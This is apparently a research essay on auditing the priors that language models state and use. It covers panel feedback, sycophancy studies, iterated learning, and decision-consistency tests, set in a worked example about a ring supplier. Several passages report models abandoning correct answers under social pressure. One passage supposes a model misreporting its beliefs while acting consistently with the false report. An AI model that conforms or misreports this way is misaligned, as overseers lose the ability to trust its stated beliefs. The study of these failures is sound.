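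### Mixing models and pooling answers

Mixing models helps, but less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent judges of similar ability would almost never all be wrong together.

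Models from different companies don't necessarily make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Google Gemma model and a large Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so choosing the best model from each company may not give much diversity. The manufacturer should measure the error correlation on his own seed questions.

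*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) is the most direct test of feedback between models. Groups of three models forecast 202 events, saw each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together with the same background information, feedback reduced their error score by about 4%. The gain was similar when each model had different information, but it could have been due to chance. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse scores after feedback. The 4% reduction was statistically significant, but it was one of four comparisons and Schneider and Schramm didn't adjust for that, so the benefit of mixing models is plausible but not firmly established.

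After the last round, the manufacturer may want to combine the answers into one prior. A *linear pool* averages the distributions. A *logarithmic pool* raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so the total probability is one.

Suppose one model's distribution for the defect rate is Beta(2, 38), with a mean of 5%, and another's is Beta(12, 28), with a mean of 30%. With equal weights, both the linear and logarithmic pools have a mean of 17.5%. The linear pool has two humps and a standard deviation of about 14 points, so it preserves the disagreement. The logarithmic pool is Beta(7, 33), which has a single hump and a standard deviation of 6 points. It is centred near a value that is unlikely under both original distributions. The probability of a rate above 17.5% is only 0.5% under the first, and the probability of a rate below 17.5%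 is 3% under the second.

*LLM-Prior* prefers the logarithmic pool because combining the priors and then updating on the inspection data gives the same result as updating each prior first and then combining them. This property is useful, but the linear pool is better for an audit because it shows that the models disagree, and reporting the two priors separately is better still.

The choice of pooling method probably matters less for single probabilities. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the mean, trimmed mean and median of ten forecasts had almost identical error scores (0.1140, 0.1142 and 0.1138), and all three were much better than one forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that the usual argument for averaging log-odds assumes independent, well-calibrated judges, which models usually aren't.

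More complicated formulas can't remove errors the models share. Kohli found that established methods, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. A panel may not even beat its best member. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a combination of all 20 models predicted the success of new ventures less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone.

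### Correcting a mistake or giving in

A revision is useful if the feedback exposes an inconsistency. Suppose a model gives a Beta(2, 18) prior for the defect rate but also answers that a box of ten rings will almost certainly contain a defective one. The prior implies a 42% chance that the box has no defective rings, so at least one of the answers must change. The questioner should point out the conflict without saying which answer to change. If the model changes its estimate because "most panelists gave 20%", it may just be conforming to the panel.

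Both reactions occurred in the ransomware study. The worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who paid. The question was meant to be about the size of a ransom when a victim pays, but four of the five personas on each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. One Opus 4.1 persona understood the question as intended and answered $575,000. After a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that its first estimate had been an outlier. The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its answer and explained that the others had probably confused the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

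Feedback pushed the Opus 4.1 panel closer to agreement on a misreading of the question. Rewording the question solved this, and every persona's initial estimate for the least capable AI was then within 6% of $550,000. When one panelist disagrees strongly, the manufacturer should therefore read that panelist's reasons before sending the panel a summary.

### Sending misleading feedback on purpose

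A written explanation won't always reveal why a model changed its answer, so it is worth running a control. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, provide a good example. They asked six small open models multiple-choice questions, inserted some text and asked again. The table shows how often the models abandoned answers that had been correct:

| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
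|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect came from repeating an answer, not from attributing it to someone. A mediator's summary that repeats the panel's median several times could have a similar effect. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the text that had changed their answers.

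For the velter rings, suppose the model's first median is 9% and the panel's is 14%. The manufacturer can make four copies of the conversation at that point. He asks the model to reconsider in the first copy and gives it the panel's real summary in the second. In the third, he gives it a false summary with a median of 4%, which is as far below the model's median as the panel's is above it. In the fourth, he gives it a summary about an unrelated product. He should repeat each version several times. If the model will keep working in a conversation that contains false feedback, he should tell it afterwards that the feedback was false.

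If simply asking the model to reconsider moves the median by one point and showing it the real summary moves it by four, only about three points are due to the summary. If the false summary moves the median just as far the other way, the model is probably following the number regardless of the reasons given. Some movement can be sensible, because another expert's estimate is evidence if that expert knows something the model doesn't. But another copy of the same model with the same information is not a new source, so its number alone should hardly change the answer.

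The manufacturer should also include feedback that ought to change the answer, such as a real inspection record. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answer would look ideal. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. The suggestion was correct on half of the test questions, so Opus 5 adopted fewer wrong suggestions partly because it adopted fewer suggestions overall.

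Given an inspection record, Bayes' rule provides a standard for how far the model's answer should move. *BASIL* (2025) uses this standard to measure whether hearing someone's opinion makes a model's updates less accurate. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), advice that contradicted a model's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supportive advice changed it by nearly the right amount. A summary that disagrees with the model may therefore have too much influence, even when it contains real information.

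### Does feedback reveal a prior or create one?

One could object that the final prior came from the conversation, because the model had no settled view about velter rings and repeated the one in the summary. O'Hagan asks a similar question about human groups: "Whose probability distribution is this?" In SHELF, it belongs to an imaginary impartial observer. That is reasonable for someone who wants the best available estimate, but an audit is about the assumptions of the particular model that will choose the supplier.

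The objection is strong, and the manufacturer can't answer it by asking the model whether it agrees with the final prior, because the summary is still in the model's context. He should keep the first-round answers and test which round's answers better predict the model's behaviour in a new conversation without the panel's discussion.

Suppose the first round gave a prior of Beta(2, 18) and the last gave Beta(6, 34). After two defects in ten parts, the estimated defect rates are 13.3% and 16%. The manufacturer drops any supplier above 15%, so he would keep this one under the first prior and drop it under the last. He can give fresh copies of the model the rule and the inspection result, and see what they decide. He would need to repeat this with other samples and thresholds, because many priors could lead to the same decision.

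If the last-round prior predicts the decisions better, the feedback probably helped the model state an assumption it was already using. If the first-round prior does better, the rounds changed what the model said without revealing what it normally uses. The last-round prior may still be more accurate, and the manufacturer could put it in the prompt when asking the model to choose a supplier. That would give the model a new assumption, which he should record as his own choice.

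## Inferring the assumption from the model's answers

*Iterated learning* requires only ordinary estimates from the model, whereas every procedure so far requires the model to describe its prior. The questioner gives the model some data, asks for an estimate, draws new data from that estimate, and repeats the cycle.

The idea comes from research on how languages change. In 2001, Simon Kirby modelled a line of learners, each of whom learns a language from the previous learner's sentences and then produces sentences for the next. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that if the learners are Bayesian, the line eventually reflects their shared prior, whatever language it started with. Psychologists then used the procedure to uncover people's priors. For the velter rings, it would go like this:

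1. Tell the model that two of ten inspected rings were defective, and ask for the supplier's defect rate.
2. Suppose the model answers 12%. Have a computer simulate ten rings, each with a 12% chance of being defective, and count the defects.
3. Open a fresh conversation, give the model the new count, and ask again.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and keep the last estimate.
5. Run many such chains. If the method works, the spread of the last estimates matches the model's prior.

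To see why this might work, suppose that the model follows Bayes' rule and that each estimate is a random draw from its posterior. Suppose also that the estimates at some step already follow the prior, p(θ). The counts simulated from them then follow p(k), the distribution of counts that the model expects before it sees any rings. For each count, the model draws a new estimate θ′ from p(θ′ | k), so the new estimates follow

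Σ p(θ′ | k) × p(k) = Σ p(k | θ′) × p(θ′) = p(θ′)

The sums run over all possible counts. The first equality is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the counts add up to one. So once the estimates follow the prior, they still follow it after another cycle. If they start from a different distribution, they move towards the prior, because every cycle applies the prior again and further reduces the influence of the original data. Statisticians call this procedure a *Gibbs sampler*. It draws from the joint distribution of two unknowns, here the defect rate and the count, by drawing each in turn given the other.

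### GPT-4's priors

Zhu and Griffiths appear to have been the first to use this method on a large language model's in-context answers. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps on an April 2024 version of GPT-4 at temperature 1, so the model sampled each token with the probability it had assigned to that token.

In one task, GPT-4 read how many of 16 DNA fragments were active without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 were active with it. It then estimated the strength of the protein's effect and of the background causes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The computer used these estimates to simulate new counts. The resulting priors looked similar to those earlier researchers had found in people.

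Nobody knew GPT-4's real prior, unlike that of a transformer trained on a known prior, so Zhu and Griffiths tested the result indirectly. They collected new judgements from GPT-4 using 8, 16 or 32 fragments and checked how well Bayesian models with different priors predicted those judgements. The "sparse and strong" prior in the table, which comes from research on people, favours a few powerful causes.

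| Prior | Error when the protein activates | Error when the protein suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.29 |

This is a modest result, since a uniform prior requires no elicitation and did almost as well. The recovered prior did give a higher correlation with GPT-4's judgements in both cases (0.86 against 0.85, and 0.79 against 0.72). But errors of about 0.2 are large on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the Bayesian models' error probably had little to do with the choice of prior. The test was also not very sensitive, because a weak prior has little influence when there are 32 fragments.

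The peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched the peaks of people's for six everyday quantities, including men's lifespans, film revenues and cake baking times. The overall shapes were also similar, with the main exception of the reigns of Pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 judged better. These comparisons were made by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs.

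GPT-4 was given the result of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in a hundred more. The final estimates clustered near 0% and 100% heads. Experiments on people have produced the same U-shaped distribution, but it would be strange to believe that most coins almost always land on the same side.

### Best guesses instead of random draws

The proof requires each answer to be a random draw from the posterior. Someone asked for a defect rate would normally give a best guess, and a model may do the same.

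Suppose the model's prior is Beta(2, 18), which has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.065, and each step uses ten rings. If the model samples, the chains recover the standard deviation of 0.065. If it always reports its posterior mean, each estimate is (2 + k)/30, and the estimates vary only because the counts do. The counts vary because each sample is random and because the chains' previous estimates differ. Let m be the prior mean, n the number of rings per step, and V the long-run variance of the estimates. Then

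V = [n × (m(1 − m) − V) + n² × V] / (a + b + n)²

and solving for V gives

V = n × m(1 − m) / [(a + b + n)² − n² + n]

Here that is 0.9/810, so the standard deviation is about 0.033. The method makes the model's uncertainty look half as large as it is. The Beta prior with this mean and standard deviation is Beta(8, 72), which is equivalent to 80 rings of evidence instead of 20.

Larger samples reduce the error but don't remove it:

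| Rings per step | Standard deviation if the model samples | Standard deviation if it reports its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.045 |

The manufacturer can therefore test whether the model samples from its posterior by running the chains to convergence with different sample sizes. If the spread changes, it doesn't. A quicker test is to give the model the same count many times in fresh conversations. After two defects in ten, a model that samples from this posterior would give answers with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. If nearly every answer is 13%, the model is giving a best guess instead.

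In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and Griffiths note that GPT-4's priors are often less variable than people's. GPT-4 may have narrower priors, but the same pattern would appear if it gave its best guess each time instead of sampling from its prior. Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model can still be nearly certain to write one particular best guess.

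If a model does reliably report its mean, the manufacturer doesn't need a chain. He can work out a and b from two estimates, as in the imaginary-sample method for Beta priors. (Capstick and colleagues work backwards in a similar way when they fit a linear model to in-context predictions.)

### How quickly a chain forgets its start

Even a model that samples correctly needs enough steps. On average, one step changes the estimate like this:

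new estimate = m + [n / (n + a + b)] × (old estimate − m)

At each step, the starting point's influence is multiplied by n/(n + a + b). With a Beta(2, 18) prior and ten rings (n = 10), this factor is one third, and almost no influence remains after 12 steps. With a much weaker prior (a + b = 1), the factor is 10/11, so 32% of the influence remains after 12 steps and it takes 49 steps to fall below 1%. The method is therefore slowest for models with weak priors, whose estimates stay close to the data.

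In *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials*, Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008) proved that this factor governs the long-run speed of convergence. They also showed how much a chain slows down when the sample at each step is larger. With a uniform prior and 100 observations per step, a chain that starts at one extreme is still far from its final distribution after 50 steps, but close to it after 200. The manufacturer can speed up his chains by simulating fewer rings at each step. With one ring per step and a + b = 1, the influence of the starting point halves at each step.

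It is also easy to stop a chain too early. Zhu and Griffiths list the coin-flip chains as having converged after one step, even though the distribution kept spreading towards the extremes. For the causal task, they checked convergence with a Mann-Whitney test, which detects a tendency towards higher or lower values. If they used the same test for the coin, it could easily have missed estimates spreading equally in both directions.

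Cui and Yu offer a different explanation for the U shape. If a model has no prior and repeats the observed share of heads, then a + b = 0 and the factor is 1, so the chains' average estimate stays where it started. In each chain, ten simulated flips eventually all come up the same way. The model then estimates 0% or 100% heads, and every later sample gives the same result. If the chains start at an average of 50% heads, half of them end at each extreme. Zhu and Griffiths started theirs at 30%, 50% and 70%, so a model with no prior would also have produced a symmetrical U.

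Cui and Yu therefore recommend running chains from different starting points and comparing where they end. They tried this on six models, though not on the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths had used. GPT-4o-mini's results depended on the starting point, almost exactly as expected if the model repeats the observed share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Claude 3 Haiku's results peaked around 50% from every starting point, and Llama 3.1 70B favoured low shares of heads. GPT-4o's chains nearly all ended at 100% heads. This doesn't show that GPT-4o assumes every coin always lands heads, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so its chains could get stuck only at the other extreme.

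On lifespans, all six models converged to similar distributions from different starts. Cui and Yu take this as a sign that the models were sampling, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model always reports the mean of a Beta(2, 18) posterior, the influence of its starting point fades at the same rate as if it were sampling, yet its answers have half the correct standard deviation. Varying the start can reveal a chain that still depends on it, but the manufacturer also needs to repeat the same question to find out whether the model is giving best guesses rather than sampling.

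### Drawing the data the way the model expects

The computer has to simulate new data the way the model assumes the data arose. This is simple for coin flips, but the lifespan task shows how it can go wrong. At each step, the computer picked a random age between 1 and the lifespan GPT-4 had just predicted, as if someone had met the man at a random moment in his life. But the prompt asked how long a random man of that age might live. A natural way to answer is to consider only men who reach that age and ignore the chance of meeting the man at that moment.

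If a model answers that way, the chain converges to a distribution proportional to h × p(h), where p(h) is the model's prior over lifespans h, rather than to the prior itself. This weights a life of 80 years twice as heavily as one of 40. For lifespans with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 15, it raises the average by only three years. The distortion could be much larger for film revenues, because a few films earn far more than the rest.

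Zhu and Griffiths also used the method on future events, where this problem is more serious. They told GPT-4 when human-level AI would arrive and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew a new date for human-level AI at random between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The median of the final answers was 2042. The same design gave medians of 2045 for reaching zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony.

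But suppose a model has no view about when superhuman AI will arrive, and always answers that it will come 9.5 years after human-level AI. If one answer is x years after 2024, the next is 9.5 plus a random fraction of x. The answers eventually settle around a median of 2042, the same as GPT-4's. We can't tell from the chain whether GPT-4 was also adding a fixed number of years or making a real forecast. The manufacturer should therefore ask the model how it thinks the data arose, or describe the sampling in the prompt, before trusting a chain.

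### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The method also assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule, and researchers disagree about how well models do this.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the more favourable evidence. It tested small open models on coin flips, using the probabilities they assigned to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Telling a model the coin's bias often had little effect. Models without instruction training typically gave heads a probability of 60–80% whatever the prompt said. Showing the models example flips worked better, and as few as three improved their predictions considerably.

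Gupta and colleagues found that when the coin's bias changed halfway through a sequence, the models' predictions fairly closely followed a version of Bayes' rule with fading memory. In this version, each new flip first multiplies a and b by a number γ (gamma) slightly below 1, then adds one to a or b, so the original prior fades along with the old flips. If γ is 0.9, for example, the total weight of the prior and the evidence settles at ten flips, however many the model sees. Fading memory makes the order of the flips matter, so it is safer to give a model a total, such as "two of ten", than a list of results.

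*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors in updating. The study showed seven open models (3 to 70 billion parameters) a hundred coin flips one at a time. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A moderate prior should hardly matter after a hundred flips, so these errors probably came from the updating. The smaller models also gave noticeably different predictions when they saw the same flips in a single prompt.

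Errors of this kind may do less harm to iterated learning than reporting best guesses does. Suppose a model with a Beta(2, 18) prior counts every ring twice but still samples from the resulting distribution. With ten rings per step, the chains would have a standard deviation of 0.075 instead of 0.065. If the model counted every ring as half a ring, the standard deviation would be 0.063. Either error would matter less to the manufacturer than reporting the mean, which gives a standard deviation of 0.033.

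*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. It tests the *martingale property*, which requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average when data the model generated is added to what it has seen. For example, a model with a Beta(2, 18) prior that has seen two defects in ten rings gives the next ring a 13.3% chance of being defective. Suppose the model generates that ring itself. If the generated ring is defective, the chance for the following one rises to 16.1%, and if it is sound, the chance falls to 12.9%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average is still 13.3%. An average of 15% would violate the property, because the model's predictions would have shifted on average without any new evidence.

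A model that treats the order of the data as irrelevant and updates by Bayes' rule must have this property. Falck and colleagues tested for it in models including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Given 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and disease. A mistaken choice of prior can't explain the coin results, because after 50 flips very different priors lead to almost the same test.

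Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they saw more flips. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. This overconfidence is a particular problem on a new task, where data are scarce.

These failures mean that no single prior can account exactly for everything a model predicts, but they don't rule out iterated learning. In that method, the computer simulates the data and each step starts a fresh conversation, so the model doesn't build up errors over a hundred data points it generated itself. The good results with short sequences are more relevant to a chain that uses ten rings at a time.

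Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail such tests but argue that the failures often reduce predictive accuracy only slightly. A transformer's prediction from a series of coin flips often depends on their order, whereas a Bayesian's would not. Chlon and colleagues measured the loss in bits. After 256 observations with two possible outcomes, the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than a Bayesian's. Averaging the predictions over different orders brought them even closer to the Bayesian's.

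With that much data, nearly any sensible method makes the same predictions, as Chlon and colleagues acknowledge. Their small-sample results are more informative. After four observations, the models' averaged predictions were clearly closer to a Bayesian's than to the observed share. This is good evidence that these models use something like a prior rather than just repeating the data as GPT-4o-mini did with coins.

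A small average loss can still affect a decision. If the right estimate of the defect rate is 13.3%, an estimate of 17.9% adds an average of only about 0.011 bits of loss on the next ring, but it is above the 15% threshold for dropping a supplier. The manufacturer can reduce the effect of order by shuffling the inspection results several times and averaging the model's estimates.

Chlon and colleagues also say that their results don't show that transformers literally sample from a posterior, which the proof for iterated learning requires. A model can predict the next ring almost perfectly and still give the wrong spread when asked for a defect rate. Samanta and colleagues make the related point that the probability of the next flip reveals only the mean of a model's posterior.

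Falck and colleagues' work suggests another way to find the spread without asking for a defect rate. The manufacturer can have the model invent a long run of inspection results, record the share of defective rings, and repeat this many times. For a Bayesian model with no real data in the prompt, those shares would follow its prior. But short runs add a lot of random variation, and models drifted on long ones in the tests.

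The centre of an iterated-learning chain is a more reliable guide to the model's prior than its width. With a Beta(2, 18) prior, the chains settle around 10% whether the model samples, reports its mean or counts every ring twice, provided the computer simulates the data the way the model assumes. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the general pattern of iterated learning holds for learners that aren't Bayesian. The manufacturer can therefore use a chain to find out which defect rate the model favours. To find out how strongly the model favours it, he should change the inspection results and see how far the estimate moves. These experiments all used models that are now old or small, so he should run the checks on the model he will use to choose a supplier.

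## Checking whether the model acts on what it says

Suppose the model states a prior for the defect rate of velter rings with a mean of 10% and a weight of 20 parts, which is Beta(2, 18). In a fresh conversation, the manufacturer tells it that three of ten inspected rings were defective and asks it to estimate the rate. The stated prior implies (2 + 3)/(20 + 10), or 16.7%, but the model answers 25%.

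If the prior in use also has a mean of 10%, its weight w must satisfy

(0.1w + 3) / (w + 10) = 0.25

so w is about 3.3 parts, not 20. But 25% would also fit a prior with the full weight of 20 parts and a mean of 22.5%. The manufacturer can tell these apart by inventing more inspection results:

| Defects in ten parts | Stated prior, Beta(2, 18) | Mean 10%, weight 3.3 | Mean 22.5%, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
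| 0 | 6.7% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 17.5% | 21.7% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Two defects in ten make the best test of a decision, because the stated prior leads to keeping the supplier and both of the others lead to dropping it. With three, the estimates differ but the decisions don't, since every prior puts the supplier above the 15% limit. With one, a model using the weak prior would look perfectly faithful, because the observed share equals the prior mean.

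The estimates can't show why the model gives its prior so little weight. A model that started from Beta(2, 18) but counted every ring six times would give the same answers as one with a prior weight of 3.3, whatever the inspector found. The reason matters to someone trying to correct the model's decisions, but not to someone who only wants to predict them.

### Comparing whole distributions

Capstick and colleagues made this kind of comparison for regression coefficients in medical prediction. To get the stated priors, they asked the model for a best guess and standard deviation for every coefficient, using their 100 rewordings of the prompt, then mixed the resulting bell curves into one prior per coefficient.

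They recovered the prior in use from the same model's predictions:

1. Invent 25 patients, drawing each feature at random between −5 and 5, on a scale where real patients have a standard deviation of 1.
2. Without showing the model any real data, ask it to predict each patient's outcome as a linear model would.
3. Fit a linear model to the 25 predictions and record its coefficients.
4. Do this five times for each of the 100 prompts, and treat the spread of the coefficients as the prior in use.

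They then measured the gap between the two priors with the *energy statistic*, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. It was 0.15 for an underactive thyroid, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for the progression of diabetes and 0.39 for urinary infections. These gaps are large. On the usual definition, two bell curves of equal width score 0.15 if their centres are about 0.85 standard deviations apart, and 0.39 if they are about 1.7 apart.

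The urinary-infection data were private, so the model could not have been trained on them. They came from 78 people with dementia, whose homes had sensors, and covered 371 days on which a urine test had confirmed or ruled out an infection. The gap was about the same as for the public diabetes data, so memorisation probably doesn't explain it.

Capstick and colleagues suggest that the stated prior may misrepresent what the model knows, or that the model may know what it states but fail to use it when predicting. They favour the second explanation because the priors the model used when predicting were often centred near zero, as if it had no idea whether a feature raised or lowered the outcome. The stated priors clearly contained some knowledge. In predicting urinary infections, a simple statistical model was more accurate with them than with an uninformative prior, however many labelled days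 it learned from, and it reached the same peak accuracy 220 days earlier in the study.

That is useful to someone who wants to use the model's knowledge, but not to an auditor, because under either explanation the stated prior was a poor guide to the model's own predictions.

In a recovered prior, the spread between fits matches the model's uncertainty only if the model draws new coefficients each time instead of repeating its best guess. Iterated learning has the same problem. A small gap between the stated and recovered priors can also mean very little. For heart disease, the stated prior consisted largely of standard bell curves centred on zero, so the two priors may have matched partly because neither contained much information.

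The comparison used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. The method still works on any model that will make predictions for invented cases.

### Two tests that don't assume a goal

Decisions are harder to interpret than estimates because they depend on the weight a model gives each outcome as well as on its beliefs. If a model states a low risk and still drops the supplier, the stated risk may be misleading, or the model may give defective parts a very high weight. Yamin and colleagues devised two tests that don't require guessing those weights.

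The first test checks whether the model's actions reveal anything about the outcome that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 suppliers a 30% chance of sending a bad batch. In separate conversations, it drops 40 of them and keeps 60. Then 20 of the dropped suppliers and 10 of the kept ones send bad batches. The stated probabilities were perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 suppliers sent bad batches. But half of the dropped suppliers did, compared with a sixth of the kept ones, so the model's decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out.

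This reasoning holds however the model weighs the possible outcomes. If it really believed 30% for every supplier, it would have the same reason to drop each one. It might drop all of them, none of them or a random 40, but it could not pick out the bad ones. However, the test assumes that the model cares only about its action and the outcome. A model that avoided one country's suppliers for some unrelated reason would fail the test if those suppliers also happened to be worse.

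The second test checks whether actions move in step with the stated probability. If p is the probability of a bad batch, the expected value of action a is

u(a, good) + p × d_a, where d_a = u(a, bad) − u(a, good)

and u is how much the model values each result. As p rises, actions with a larger d_a become relatively more attractive, so the model should shift towards them. Let q_a(p) be how often it takes action a after stating p. Then the sum

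Σ q_a(p) × d_a

should never fall as p rises. With only two actions, keep and drop, this means that a higher stated risk should never make dropping less common. With more actions, a computer searches for any set of d_a values that makes the sum rise from the lowest stated risks to the highest. If it finds none, no goals of this kind can explain the choices.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and unexplained crying in young children. Models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The first column of results shows how much adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced prediction error, a reduction that would be zero for a faithful model.

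| Model | Error reduction from knowing the action | Tasks where choices clearly moved with stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a strict version of the first test, though often by a small margin. On the second test, Llama-4 Scout's choices about fever moved in the wrong direction. In the other six cases without a clear result, the choices were consistent with no change or a slight rise. Failures on the first test were largest for heart disease, where the average error reduction was 16.3%, so a model that passes in one subject needs testing again in another.

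Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not fix the first kind of failure, because changing every "30%" to "40%" still leaves the good and bad suppliers with the same number.

Passing both tests would not prove that a model reports its beliefs honestly, since a sophisticated enough model could misreport them and act consistently with the false report. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving it. A model can also pass while breaking the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues compared each stated probability with the weighted average of the probabilities the model gave after learning one more fact about the patient. The two should be equal but often weren't, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

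The manufacturer can run the first test only on past suppliers whose record he knows. The second needs only the model's statements and decisions, so he can use it on velter rings straight away.

### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder worked in the opposite direction, inferring a model's belief from many answers and then checking how well a single stated probability could replace those answers. They tested nine models on screening for kidney disease, the outcomes of social-science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Each model gave 16 outputs per case: a numerical probability, two coarser judgements of likelihood and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

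Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, a model might have to decide whether to screen a patient under a rule that says to screen if the chance of disease is at least 10%. In the second decision, it would be told instead that missing a case is nine times as bad as a needless test. In the third, it would decide whether to take a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Someone who maximises expected points should switch from no to yes at a 10% chance of disease in all three.

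The analysis gives each case one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For each decision,

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z)

where α and β depend on the question but not on the case. After estimating these from some cases, Smolin and Wilder took new ones, inferred z from part of the outputs and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions.

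For the best models, the stated probability alone kept over 90% of this predictive value, measured above chance. For example, if all the other answers together rank 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability would rank at least 86% correctly. This is the strongest evidence so far that asking a capable model for its belief is worthwhile.

But a model can rank cases correctly without acting at the right threshold. A model told to drop suppliers at a 10% risk could wait until the risk reached 40% and still get a perfect score, because α accounts for the difference. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the probability at which each model switched its choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and its switching point changed little with the wording. Weaker models often switched at a higher probability when the same choice was presented as a bet.

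Bets like these can also test a prior over a defect rate, if the manufacturer chooses an event that the two candidate priors give clearly different chances. The stated prior, Beta(2, 18), gives a 20% chance that the rate is above 15%, and the weaker prior with the same mean gives 23%, so a bet on that event would hardly distinguish them. The chances that the rate is above 30% are 1% under the stated prior and 10% under the weaker one. The manufacturer could offer the model a bet that wins 19 points if the rate is above 30% and loses one point otherwise, which is worth taking if the chance is over 5%. The model should decline if it is using its stated prior and accept if it is using the weaker one.

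A mismatch can also arise because the model reasoned differently on two occasions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The manufacturer should therefore compare averages over many conversations. He could also copy a conversation after the model has reasoned, then ask for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other.

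### When decisions contradict the stated belief

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) found much less agreement between stated beliefs and actions in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked the models for the probability of events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side its belief favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side. Nearly all the models had bet sensibly on a fair coin, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle.

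The bets weren't random either, since each model mostly took the same side under two instructions about risk. One possible explanation is that the models treated the market price as evidence. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance and then sees a market price of 85%. Acting on its stated estimate means betting against the event, but it might raise its estimate instead. The coin test can't rule this out, because a market price adds no information about a fair coin. Smolin and Wilder's bets had fixed payoffs and no market, which may partly explain their better results. They also tested some newer models and let them reason before answering.

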